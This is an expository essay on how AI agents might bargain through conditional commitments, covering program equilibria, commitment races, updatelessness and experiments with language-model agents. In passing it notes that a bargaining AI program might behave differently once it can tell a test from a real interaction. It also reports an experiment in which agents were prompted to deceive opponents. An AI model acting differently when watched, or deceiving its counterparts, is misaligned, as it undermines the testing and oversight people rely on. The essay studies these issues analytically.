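The proof uses a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The programs can verify that it has one, and combining this with Ψ gives them a proof that both cooperate, so they cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ means, so the argument proves Ψ, and the programs cooperate. Critch's extension shows that the proofs fit within the length limit when *k* is large.

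*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler program. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the resulting action. When two such programs meet, Alice's simulates Bob's, which simulates Alice's, and so on, but each run has a chance ε of cooperating without simulating further. When one does, every run above it copies that action. With ε at 5%, the chain is 20 runs long on average, and it always ends in cooperation.

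Bob can't gain by defecting some of the time. If his program cooperates with probability *c*, Alice's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*, and his expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] + (1 − *c*)

which rises with *c* whenever ε is below two-thirds. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

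Simulation works even on a program nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network. It is harder to use with three players, because each program has to run two others, each of those has to run two more, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared source of random numbers that determines when they stop. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs based on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

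*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and a proof-based one also cooperate with each other, so players don't have to choose the same method. This largely solves the brittleness problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program loses nothing by answering defection with defection, because that is the better reply anyway. In the 60/40 game, if Alice answers a hard demand with a hard demand, she gets 0 instead of the 40 she would get by being soft. Suppose she submits Oesterheld's program with "soft" in place of "cooperate", and Bob submits one that always demands 60. Her program is soft 5% of the time and copies his hard demand the rest of the time, so she gets 2 units on average.

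Proof-based programs can also fail in bargaining, where the players need to do different things. A program might reasonably demand 60 unless it can prove that the other program will demand 60, in which case it accepts 40. If both players submit this program, the two copies act alike because they are identical. If they found a proof that the other demands 60, both would accept 40 and the proof would be wrong. A sound proof system contains no such proof, so both programs demand 60 and both players get nothing.

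### What the commitment folk theorem allows

A *folk theorem* shows that nearly every reasonable outcome of a game can be an equilibrium once the players have some extra resource, such as repeated play. Tennenholtz proved one for program games. Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved one for conditional commitments more generally, including some that don't involve software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives two examples: shops that promise to match competitors' prices, and legal contracts, where each party's promise to perform depends on the other's.

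Besides the earlier conditions of complete information, conditional commitments and joint randomisation, the theorem requires that any two commitment devices together produce definite actions. Commitment must also be voluntary, so that a player can decline and play the original game. Under these conditions, any outcome of a two-player game is an equilibrium outcome if it gives each player at least what they could get against an opponent trying to minimise their payoff.

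Devices must produce definite actions because conditional promises can be circular. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study players who make their actions depend directly on each other's actions. Suppose Alice's rule is to be hard if Bob is soft and soft if Bob is hard, and Bob has the same rule about her. Two outcomes are consistent with both rules, one with 60 for Alice and one with 60 for Bob, and the rules don't determine which occurs. Bastianello and Ismail treat this as a disagreement and, in their main model, give both players the worst payoff in the game. The devices of Kalai and colleagues avoid the ambiguity but, as the example shows, don't remove the bargaining problem that produced it.

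In the 60/40 game, each player can secure 40 by being soft, so the theorem covers every division from 60/40 to 40/60, with lotteries for the splits in between. For a 55/45 split, the players toss a coin between the outcome where only Alice is hard and the one where both are soft. Each submits a device that carries out this lottery if the other's device is its counterpart, and demands 60 otherwise. Neither wants to switch, because a player who submits anything else faces a hard demand and gets at most 40, while the lottery gives Alice 55 and Bob 45 on average.

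The same construction works for every other split in the range, such as 52/48 or 45/55. If Alice submits the device for 55/45 and Bob submits the one for 45/55, the devices don't match, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Conditional commitments have replaced a choice between two peaceful equilibria with a choice among infinitely many, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

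It doesn't rule out waste either. If Alice and Bob fight 20% of the time and split equally otherwise, each gets 40 on average, so this is also an equilibrium outcome. In the original game's mixed equilibrium, they fight only 4% of the time.

### What the players must be able to read and work out

Program games assume that the code is readable. Critch and colleagues defend this by pointing out that software can already read other software and that companies can read each other's bylaws. They add that a Nash equilibrium already requires players to know each other's strategies somehow, and that players who know this much could often show each other their programs instead. But as with attested code, a neural network's parameters don't show how it will bargain. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, add that rearranging a network's hidden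 units changes its list of parameters but not its behaviour. DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards agents for being easy to read, but it also penalises agents that can't make themselves readable. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts for a language model. Bob can read a prompt, though its effect still depends on the model that interprets it.

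Programs also need enough computation. DUPOC's search takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two DUPOCs that try the known proof of mutual cooperation first will finish in a fraction of a second. But this brings back some of the brittleness, because the programmers must have similar programs and the same proof in mind. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and tolerance for differences between programs. In 2022 they left open whether DUPOC could run on an ordinary computer, but guessed that it could.

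More computation can also lead to worse outcomes. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It seems more lenient than DUPOC, since it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. If the limit on proof length is very low, two CUPODs find no proof of defection and cooperate. If the limit is high, they both defect. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem, as before, such a proof exists, and they find it.

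Simultaneous submission is easier to defend because it treats the players alike and fits developers who release their systems without having seen each other's. The order of submission also matters less than it does for fixed demands, because a program can adapt after submission. But if Bob can look up Alice's program before writing his own, whether to look becomes a strategic choice, which the model leaves out.

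The most demanding assumption is that players know how a program would have answered programs that nobody submitted. Alice's device for 55/45 deters Bob only because it would demand 60 against anything else, so he has to know about that branch even though it never runs in equilibrium. Code is unusually good for this because Bob can run a copy of Alice's program on any input, which he could never do with a human negotiator.

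By Rice's theorem, however, no general method can determine how an arbitrary program behaves on every input, and testing covers only the inputs Bob thinks of. Alice's program might also behave differently if it can distinguish a test from a real interaction. Cooper and colleagues build their programs so that a simulated copy can't make this distinction, but an AI system that bargains over real resources may have many clues about whether it is being tested.

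Even complete knowledge of the code may not be enough to predict the outcome. Critch and colleagues could not work out what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, although each is only a few lines long. They guess that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They argue that it makes little sense to assume designers are in equilibrium if those designers can't predict the result of a single game. This is a strong objection to models with elaborate programs, but a weak one when the program is "always demand 60", since its response to any other program is obvious. If agents need others to understand their commitments, they have a reason to choose crude ones, which are the most likely to clash.

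### Programs that back down

To try to avoid clashing demands, Bob could submit a flexible program, which demands 60 unless it finds that this would clash with the demand of Alice's program, in which case it accepts 40. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni's follow-up to the 2026 model of AI bargaining, argues that this may backfire. If Alice expects flexible programs, she has an incentive to add a clause to hers that demands more from any program that backs down when demands clash. Bob can foresee the clause, so he may prefer a program that doesn't back down.

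The 60/40 game shows when the argument works. Here are Bob's payoffs from a flexible program and from a rigid one that always demands 60.

| Alice's program | Bob flexible | Bob rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Always hard | 40 | 0 |
| Hard against flexible programs, soft against rigid ones | 40 | 60 |
| Flexible as well | 50 | 60 |
| Always soft | 60 | 60 |

A flexible program earns Bob 40 more than a rigid one if Alice's program is always hard, 20 less if hers has the clause, and 10 less if hers is also flexible. Ignoring the last case, Bob should be rigid if he thinks the clause is more than twice as likely as an always-hard program. Suppose he gives 50% to the clause, 20% to always hard and 30% to always soft. The rigid program is then worth 48 to him and the flexible one 46, so he picks the rigid one and accepts a 20% risk of conflict. If he moves 10 percentage points from the clause to always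 hard, the flexible program is still worth 46 but the rigid one only 42.

DiGiovanni's argument therefore describes a real incentive, but whether Bob acts on it depends on what he believes. DiGiovanni claims no more than this and denies that conflict is inevitable. The clause is attractive to Alice because it gets her 60 from a flexible Bob and 40 from a rigid one, and no program could do better against either. But she can also reason as Bob does and submit a rigid program. If both submit rigid programs, they get nothing, even though both could have made any conditional commitment.

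The size of the possible demands matters here. If Alice can demand any amount and Bob's program accepts whatever is left, her clause could ask for 99, and Bob would lose 59 rather than 20 by being flexible. He can prevent this by giving his program a floor of 40, which restores the payoffs in the table. The clause also depends on the assumption about unsubmitted programs, because Alice's program has to detect that Bob's would back down, perhaps by running it against a hard demand. This knowledge makes deterrence possible, but it also lets a player exploit a program that gives way. DiGiovanni notes that renegotiation programs, a tool for safe Pareto improvements, avoid this problem because they change their behaviour only if the other side hasn't raised its demand in response to them.

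### Language models and learning agents in these games

Until recently, researchers could test little of this because people had to write every program by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can read strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when nearly all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Most models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, scored 79.7% with step-by-step reasoning and 40.2% without it.

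These are good scores, but random guessing would get half the answers right, and every question was about the same harmless opponent. A player in a program game needs to know how a program responds to threats and to programs that read it. An error rate of about one in eight would also be serious in the 60/40 game, where a player who mistakes a rigid program for a soft one gets 0 instead of 40.

In the main experiment, agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match, each agent saw the other's previous program and the results so far. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Some agents were prompted only to maximise their payoff,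 some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread in a large population where successful types multiply. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could become all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its initial mix of types.

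Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, which seems too strong. The calculation compares three prompts, so it can't show that no other program would have done better. The agents also made little use of the ability to read each other's code, which is what sets program games apart. Their programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and turned into variants of tit for tat, which looks only at past moves. The agents still adapted to each other between matches, and a GPT-4o judge classed only 9.9% of their later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. By the end they were mostly playing an ordinary repeated game, in which seeing the opponent's last program helped them prepare, but an AI agent that bargains once over something large has no earlier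 matches to learn from.

Lin and colleagues instead held one agent's program fixed while o4-mini rewrote the other's in response, using the scores and any error messages as feedback. They then swapped the agents' roles. In three small coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best joint outcome, even where a mismatch carried a heavy penalty. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages.

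In all of these tasks, both agents wanted the same thing. The method would also settle the 60/40 game, but the winner would simply be whichever agent happened to start with the hard program. If Bob starts with it, Alice's best reply is to be soft, so Bob has no reason to change and keeps 60.

Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing bargaining. Their agents, small neural networks that learn by trial and error, propose actions and are bound only if everyone accepts the joint plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time, while their probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to about zero. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, ended up defecting. In a game where everyone gains if all contribute to a common fund but each does better by holding back, groups of two to ten agents accepted the joint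 plan more than 99% of the time. For that game, the researchers added a training penalty for proposals that left any agent worse off than no deal.

Their game most relevant to Alice and Bob is one they call purely conflicting. In each round, one player can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, and otherwise both get 0. No agreement about a single round can benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. If Alice and Bob met repeatedly, they could likewise alternate who gets 60. But Zhu's agents learned together over many games, which gave them time to settle on a pattern. Separate developers might train Alice and Bob, and if the two meet only once, they could have different expectations about who should get 60.

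## When agents commit and what they have seen by then

Different expectations do the most harm when each agent must fix its demand without seeing what the other has done. Program games assume this, since both players submit their programs at the same time. Other models let one agent commit first, or let both commit gradually. The choice of timing affects who gets 60 and whether the model predicts any conflict.

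### Three ways to represent timing

If Alice and Bob commit simultaneously, the 60/40 game has the three equilibria found at the start, including the mixed one in which each expects 48. "Simultaneously" here means that neither knows about the other's commitment when making their own. If Alice locks in her demand on Monday and Bob locks in his on Friday without having heard about hers, they are still playing the simultaneous game.

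If Alice commits first and Bob sees her demand before he chooses, he will answer a hard demand with a soft one and a soft demand with a hard one. Alice can work this out, so she is choosing between 60 and 40, and she makes the hard demand. She always gets 60 and he gets 40, and they never fight. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, Alice gains 12 and Bob loses 8.

The sequential game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Bob resolves to be hard whatever Alice does and Alice, knowing this, is soft. Game theorists usually discard it because if Alice did lock in 60, Bob would do better to abandon his resolution. That reasoning holds if he is free to abandon it. But if he has bound himself to it and Alice knew this before she chose, then Bob moved first and the model has the order wrong. When agents can commit to whole programs, who first learns about the other's program matters more than who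 first states a demand.

In the third representation, the agents commit in steps, each of which rules out some of their later options. Suppose Alice can't yet commit to a whole program, but she can bind herself to one rule: if Bob demands 40, so will she. Bob is now sure to get 50 by being soft, where before he might have got only 40. The rule leaves open what Alice will do if Bob is hard. If *q* is the chance that she gives way, the hard demand is worth 60*q* to him, so he should make it only if *q* is above 83%. Without the rule, the threshold was 80%. The rule makes the soft demand slightly more attractive to Bob, but Alice gives up the chance of getting 60 when he is soft.

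### The commitment races problem

Since the first mover gets 20 more than the second, both agents want to be first. This can lead to a *commitment race*, which the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In such a race, each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense: agents that consider only the expected consequences of their options, not how those options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves.

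Learning can weaken such an agent's bargaining position because its choice responds to every commitment it knows about. If Bob finds out that Alice has committed to demanding 60, he will settle for 40. If he can't find out, her commitment can't influence him, and if she knows this, she has less reason to make it. Bob can also find out by thinking. If he simulates Alice accurately and concludes that she will commit to 60 next week, he may settle for 40 this week, before she has committed. Kokotajlo therefore defines "first" and "later" by the order in which each agent learns things and makes choices.

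If both agents avoid learning about each other, they are back in the simultaneous game, where overconfidence can lead both to demand 60, and they may know less than they could have. In Kokotajlo's own example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. They define bullying using different textbook formulas for a reasonable split. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. Both formulas give 50 each in the 60/40 game, because Alice and Bob are in identical positions, so this clash could arise only in a less symmetrical dispute.

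The two agents would do better if both learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early. Kokotajlo offers this argument tentatively and without a formal model. Going first helps Alice only if Bob will see her commitment and respond to it, a condition the argument leaves implicit. If she knows that he won't look before he chooses, she gains nothing by committing early and might as well think for longer.

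### DiGiovanni's model of what happens before and after T

DiGiovanni's 2026 model is compatible with all three representations of timing. It divides the interaction at a time *T*, the first moment at which each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. After *T*, the agents bargain as their programs direct. They credibly report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or fighting. Bargaining ends when they agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50% and 70%. If the demands are incompatible, each agent does what it reported it would do.

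Before *T*, the agents settle which programs they will use. At any time, each can do one of three things:

- **Constrain its program.** An agent can commit to a complete program or just rule some programs out. It could delegate its remaining choices to a successor, adopt a particular decision theory, or put norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that others can audit. It makes the constraint verifiable and tries to tell the other agent, who may hear of it only after a delay.
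- **Open or close an information channel.** The channel, which could be a server that both agents trust, is how an agent learns whether the other has made a credible commitment.
- **Prepare.** This covers everything else, including thinking about strategy and developing better ways to make or verify commitments.

A partial constraint lets an agent influence the other early and leave the details until it knows more. Closing a channel can serve a similar purpose. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might lock in a high demand, but only if he expects this to affect her. She closes her channel until she can commit, to try to show him that his demand won't affect her. DiGiovanni points out that this is risky because Bob might do the same.

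The two simpler games are special cases. If both agents close their channels and commit to complete programs, they play the simultaneous game. If Alice commits to a complete program while Bob has his channel open and is still undecided, they play the sequential one. The agents therefore partly choose the order of moves, whereas a researcher who starts from either simpler game fixes it for them. The definition of *T* also implies that each agent must learn the other's program before they bargain, but an agent can put this off until it has fully committed to its own.

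DiGiovanni makes four simplifying assumptions and calls none of them trivial. Agents make only fully credible commitments, they have no private information, only two interact at a time, and the model leaves out the strategic choices of their human developers. DiGiovanni also gives a longer list of assumptions the model does not make.

| DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents... | What this allows in the example |
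|---|---|
| maximise expected utility | Bob may refuse any risk of a fight, even at good odds |
| can credibly commit to complex behaviour in hypothetical situations | Alice may be able to commit only to "always hard" |
| have fixed capabilities | Bob may learn to verify programs next year |
| commit simultaneously | Either may lock in a demand first |
| make full commitments all at once | Alice may set a minimum now and a demand later |
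| follow or converge on any particular decision theory | Each may reason differently about what its choice implies |
| can, or can't, force each other to verify commitments | Bob may or may not be able to avoid seeing Alice's program |
| have accurate beliefs about each other before *T*, or otherwise coordinate on an equilibrium or a cooperative solution | Both may demand 60 |

The model can't be solved in the way the 60/40 game can because it fixes so little. It gives no probability of conflict until someone adds what the agents believe and which commitments they can make. It is more useful for finding hidden assumptions in other arguments. For example, the argument that Alice and Bob will avoid a clash because they can read each other's programs depends on their doing so before the programs are fixed. In DiGiovanni's model, they are sure to have read them only at *T*, when both programs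 are already fixed.

### What it costs Bob to look

Bob could open his channel earlier and read Alice's program before choosing his own, but DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why Bob might not want to. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server, and the program can detect whether Bob accessed the server before locking in his own. Alice then has an incentive to add a clause that demands more if he did, because looking suggests that he will adapt to her demand. This clause is much like the one against flexible programs.

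In the 60/40 game, let Alice's program demand 60 from anyone who looked, and let *p* be the chance that it is soft towards a Bob who didn't. Bob's expected payoffs are then

- look, and give way: 40
- stay blind and be soft: 50*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 10*p*
- stay blind and be hard: 60*p*

If there is any chance that Alice will be soft, Bob does better by staying blind and being soft than by looking. If *p* is above 0.8, the same threshold as in the simultaneous game, he does better still by staying blind and being hard.

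DiGiovanni describes Bob as choosing between looking, which removes the risk of conflict but makes a worse deal more likely, and not looking, which risks conflict for a better deal. In the 60/40 game, Bob can also make a soft demand without looking, and a soft demand is compatible with anything Alice can do. Her clause gives him a reason not to look, but he risks conflict only if he is also confident enough to make the hard demand. DiGiovanni's description would fit a game in which Alice could demand any amount. Even a modest blind demand might then clash with hers, so Bob could be sure of avoiding conflict only by looking or by giving up the whole resource.

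Alice can respond to Bob's looking by demanding 60 only if she can detect that he looked. If she can't, her program is soft with probability *p* whether or not he looked. Bob can then look, answer a soft demand with a hard one and a hard demand with a soft one, and expect 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 20*p*.

| Chance that Alice is soft towards a blind Bob | Bob looks and Alice can tell | Bob looks unnoticed | Bob is blind and soft | Bob is blind and hard |
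|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| 70% | 40 | 54 | 47 | 42 |
| 90% | 40 | 58 | 49 | 54 |

In the bottom row, the best Bob can do without looking is 54. He gets 58 if he looks unnoticed and 40 if Alice can tell that he looked. He loses in the second case because Alice changes her demand when she knows what he did, and the information itself never hurts him.

DiGiovanni suggests that Alice's program might instead check directly whether Bob's choice of program depended on her demands, which would be more robust than checking whether he looked. If she can't write such a program, she could watch the server and commit to a hard demand once Bob has accessed it.

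Alice may choose to be hard even if she doesn't catch Bob looking. Suppose she thinks that he looks unnoticed with probability *s*, and that otherwise he stays blind and hard. Being hard is then worth 60*s* to her on average, and being soft is worth 40 in both cases, so she will be hard if *s* is above two-thirds. Bob therefore also has to convince her that he hasn't looked, which could be difficult for an AI agent. A server's log can show that he never opened her file, but he might have obtained a copy elsewhere or predicted her program by simulating her. And if Alice can force him to see her commitment, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel in plain view, he can't stay blind and she is the first mover.

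Not all information about Alice harms Bob in this way. DiGiovanni finds it unconvincing on its own to argue that Bob should ignore even an offer to take part in a safe Pareto improvement because responding would mean "moving second". DiGiovanni's objection is that this doesn't explain why responding to that particular information would leave Bob worse off. In the example, looking leaves Bob worse off only because Alice takes it as a sign that he will concede to a higher demand. She need not draw that conclusion if he reads an offer.

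### Whether updateless agents avoid the race

One proposed solution is for agents to be *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its earlier beliefs, even if something it has learned since makes a different action look better. If an updateless Bob learns that Alice has locked in 60, he will give way only if giving way to such commitments was already part of his best policy. He therefore doesn't seem to need to commit early or avoid information.

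In a comment on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on decision theory for AI, argues that a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant unless some "perverse" agent punishes it for learning, and that an agent who punished learning would lose by it. Alice's clause does punish Bob for looking, but whether she loses by it depends on him. She gets 60 if he gives way and nothing if he is updateless and will be hard whatever he reads. Yudkowsky is therefore right that such a Bob can safely read her program, but reading it doesn't help him avoid a clash, because he won't change his demand.

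Soto replies that updateless agents can learn whatever they like, but they must decide whether their actions should depend on what they learn. An agent whose actions do depend on it can adapt to others more easily, but others may also be able to exploit that agent. No rule gives the right balance for every set of beliefs, so agents that start from different beliefs may settle on policies that clash.

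DiGiovanni had made a similar argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). If two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on the other's demand, they are essentially playing simultaneous Chicken again. If Alice and Bob each started out 90% sure that the other would make a soft demand, both would make hard demands. They could even read each other's programs, see that they were about to get nothing, and go ahead anyway, because the policy was good given their earlier beliefs.

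DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness can prevent a different mistake, in which an agent makes a bad commitment because it never thought of an alternative. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) develops a version for this purpose. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its original beliefs and uses them to re-evaluate its plan. This might help Kokotajlo's two AIs if each had simply never heard of the other's formula for a reasonable split, but it wouldn't help Alice and Bob, who know all the options and disagree only about what the other will do.

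A related proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. In the 60/40 game, Alice could be soft towards a soft Bob and give way to a hard Bob slightly less than five times in six. Bob would then average slightly less than 50 by being hard and get 50 by being soft, so he would have no reason to be hard. But this works only if he knows her policy and chooses his own in response. If he has already locked in a hard demand without seeing her policy, they fight about one time in six and she gets about 33 on average. DiGiovanni asks why Alice should be confident that Bob will respond to her policy, given that she has deliberately avoided responding to his.

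Soto and DiGiovanni make the stronger argument. The fair policy solves the problem only in a sequential game where Alice moves first, and the two agents were racing to be the first mover. Updatelessness helps if the agents' starting beliefs lead them to compatible policies, but its definition doesn't ensure this. Whether sufficiently capable agents would converge on the same way of making decisions depends on their beliefs and reasoning, so a model of timing can't establish it.

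### Whether more capable or more careful agents would avoid it

A more optimistic essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would not need to hurry. An agent can take its time choosing a commitment, provided only that it commits before it simulates the others and before it has used so much computation on the decision that they can no longer simulate it. The essay is mainly about agents that can't communicate and that influence each other only through simulation, but the advice would also suit Alice and Bob if both could keep their channels closed.

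The essay also proposes a way to make clashes less destructive. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another 0.5% for every 1% its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it. Under the same rule, Alice and Bob would get 20 each if both demanded 60.

This helps if their demands stay the same, but making conflict less destructive also makes the hard demand more attractive. If a fight gives each of them 20 and the rest of the game is unchanged, Alice does better making the hard demand when she is more than 67% sure that Bob will be soft, down from 80%. In the mixed equilibrium they now fight 11% of the time and each expects 46.7, slightly less than the 48 they expected when a fight destroyed everything. The rule protects agents who overestimate how likely the other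 is to be soft, but it can leave agents in equilibrium slightly worse off.

Within days, the essay's author added two qualifications. First, an agent thinking about its own commitment might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately, and so learn what it was trying to avoid learning. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working. The second qualification was a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses to yield to threats could make an exception for opponents who locked in their demands before they could have known about the exception. If Bob does this, he gets 40 instead of 0 against an Alice who locked in a demand for 60 that early. He also doesn't encourage anyone to become like her, because the exception excludes everyone who knew about it. But Alice gets her 60 by committing early and in ignorance, so the race may return. The author then claimed only that the rule stops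 a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

Soto gives a more general reason to doubt that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a system improves at Go, it finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents can get better both at coordinating and at getting a little more for themselves. Coordination may still improve faster than the ability to get more, but Soto points out that this is a further assumption. The disagreement is partly about whether a model should hold the other agent's capability fixed. Alice's problem gets easier if she becomes more capable while Bob stays the same, but it may not if both improve.

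The remaining objection is that careful agents would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that agents have a reason to learn more before they commit, but the desire to influence others pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be best, so they may make their most important commitments before they are wise enough to make good ones. Kokotajlo adds that we can hope any AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to do much harm, but we shouldn't count on it.

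How much care helps depends on what Alice stands to lose by waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Bob has already locked in 60. If he hasn't, he will see Alice's commitment in time and give way. If she commits to 60 now, she expects 57 and runs a 5% risk of conflict. If she checks first, there is a chance *w* that Bob, if he hasn't already committed, locks in 60 while she is checking. She then takes 40 if he has committed and 60 if he hasn't, so she expects 59 − 19*w* and avoids conflict. Checking is better as long as *w* is below about 10.5%. If *w* is higher, Alice will commit without checking even if she has weighed everything correctly.

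Whether careful agents would wait therefore depends on how quickly their rivals can make credible commitments. Kokotajlo observes that an AI can make a drastic commitment just by altering its code. But Bob also has to convince Alice that he has done so, and if that takes months of work on verification, she loses very little by thinking for another day. Once both agents have the verification tools ready, Bob might be able to commit to 60 within that day.

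## What each agent believes about the other's strategy

Whether Alice should wait, check or lock in 60 depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to do each of these. A model that assumes Nash equilibrium sets that probability by assuming that she chooses the best option given what she expects Bob to do, and that her expectations are correct. The first assumption is ordinary rationality, but the second is much stronger because it requires the two agents' beliefs to be consistent with each other.

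In the 60/40 game, the relevant beliefs are Alice's probability that Bob will be soft and his probability that she will be. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, but only three pairs fit an equilibrium. Either Alice is sure that Bob will be soft and he is sure that she will be hard, or the reverse, or both probabilities are 0.8. If both are 0.9, as in the earlier example of two overconfident agents, each expects 54 from the hard demand and 49 from the soft one, so both choose the hard demand and get 0. An equilibrium model excludes these beliefs, so it can't represent the fight they cause.

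### What the agents would have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) describes what knowledge is enough to produce an equilibrium. If each player maximises its payoff and knows what the other will do, their actions are an equilibrium by definition. Players are usually less certain, so the paper also gives a result for their *conjectures*, the probabilities that each player assigns to the other's actions. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures.

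Two rational agents who know the payoffs and each other's rationality can both be 90% sure that the other will be soft only if neither knows what the other expects. Suppose Alice knows that Bob is 90% sure she will be soft, and that he maximises his expected payoff. She can then work out that he will be hard, so she can't also be 90% sure that he will be soft.

Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether a player could know what another player thinks. They give the example of a car buyer who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, but say they don't want to make too much of it. An AI agent that haggles with thousands of similar customers might be in a comparable position, but two agents in an unprecedented dispute have no such statistics.

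Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agents' conjectures are in equilibrium, and their actions may still clash. If Alice and Bob are each 80% sure that the other will be soft, and both know this, each is indifferent between the two demands, so both may choose the hard one. The figure of 4% for fights in the mixed equilibrium also assumes that each really is soft 80% of the time.

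With three or more players, the theorem also needs *common knowledge* of the conjectures (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and a *common prior*. Players have a common prior if their probabilities differ only because they have different information, as if they had started with the same beliefs and then learned different things.

A common prior matters with two players as well. Aumann and Brandenburger cite Aumann's 1987 result that players who have a common prior and are rational in every situation the model allows will follow a *correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which no player, given what it knows, would gain by changing its action. In the 60/40 game, Alice is hard only when she thinks Bob is at least 80% likely to be soft. Under a common prior, those probabilities also describe how often each outcome occurs. For every fight, there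 must then be at least four cases in which only Alice is hard and, by the same reasoning about Bob, at least four in which only he is, so at most one encounter in nine can end in a fight.

| What the model assumes about Alice and Bob | How often they can fight |
|---|---|
| Each maximises its payoff given some belief about the other | 0% to 100% |
| Their rationality is also common knowledge | 0% to 100% |
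| They also have a common prior | 0% to 11% |
| They play a Nash equilibrium | 0% or 4% |

The common prior assumption is critical to showing that rational agents seldom fight, but it rules out less conflict when the demands are more extreme. With demands of 90 and 10, the ceiling in the third row rises from 11% to 67%.

### Whether agents would learn to predict each other

One defence of equilibrium is that agents start with mismatched beliefs and correct them through experience. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and best-responds to its beliefs about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game. If each assigns positive probability to the other's actual strategy (a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth"), both eventually predict the play accurately and reach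 a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The grain-of-truth condition, which requires each agent to give some probability to the other's real strategy, is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob makes the same demand in every round, with a 90% chance that it is soft, and Bob thinks the same about her. In the first round both make hard demands and get nothing. Each is now certain that the other's demand is always hard, so in the second round both make soft demands and get 50, which both had considered impossible. Neither gave any probability to the other's real strategy, because each adjusted to what it saw while assuming that the other never would.

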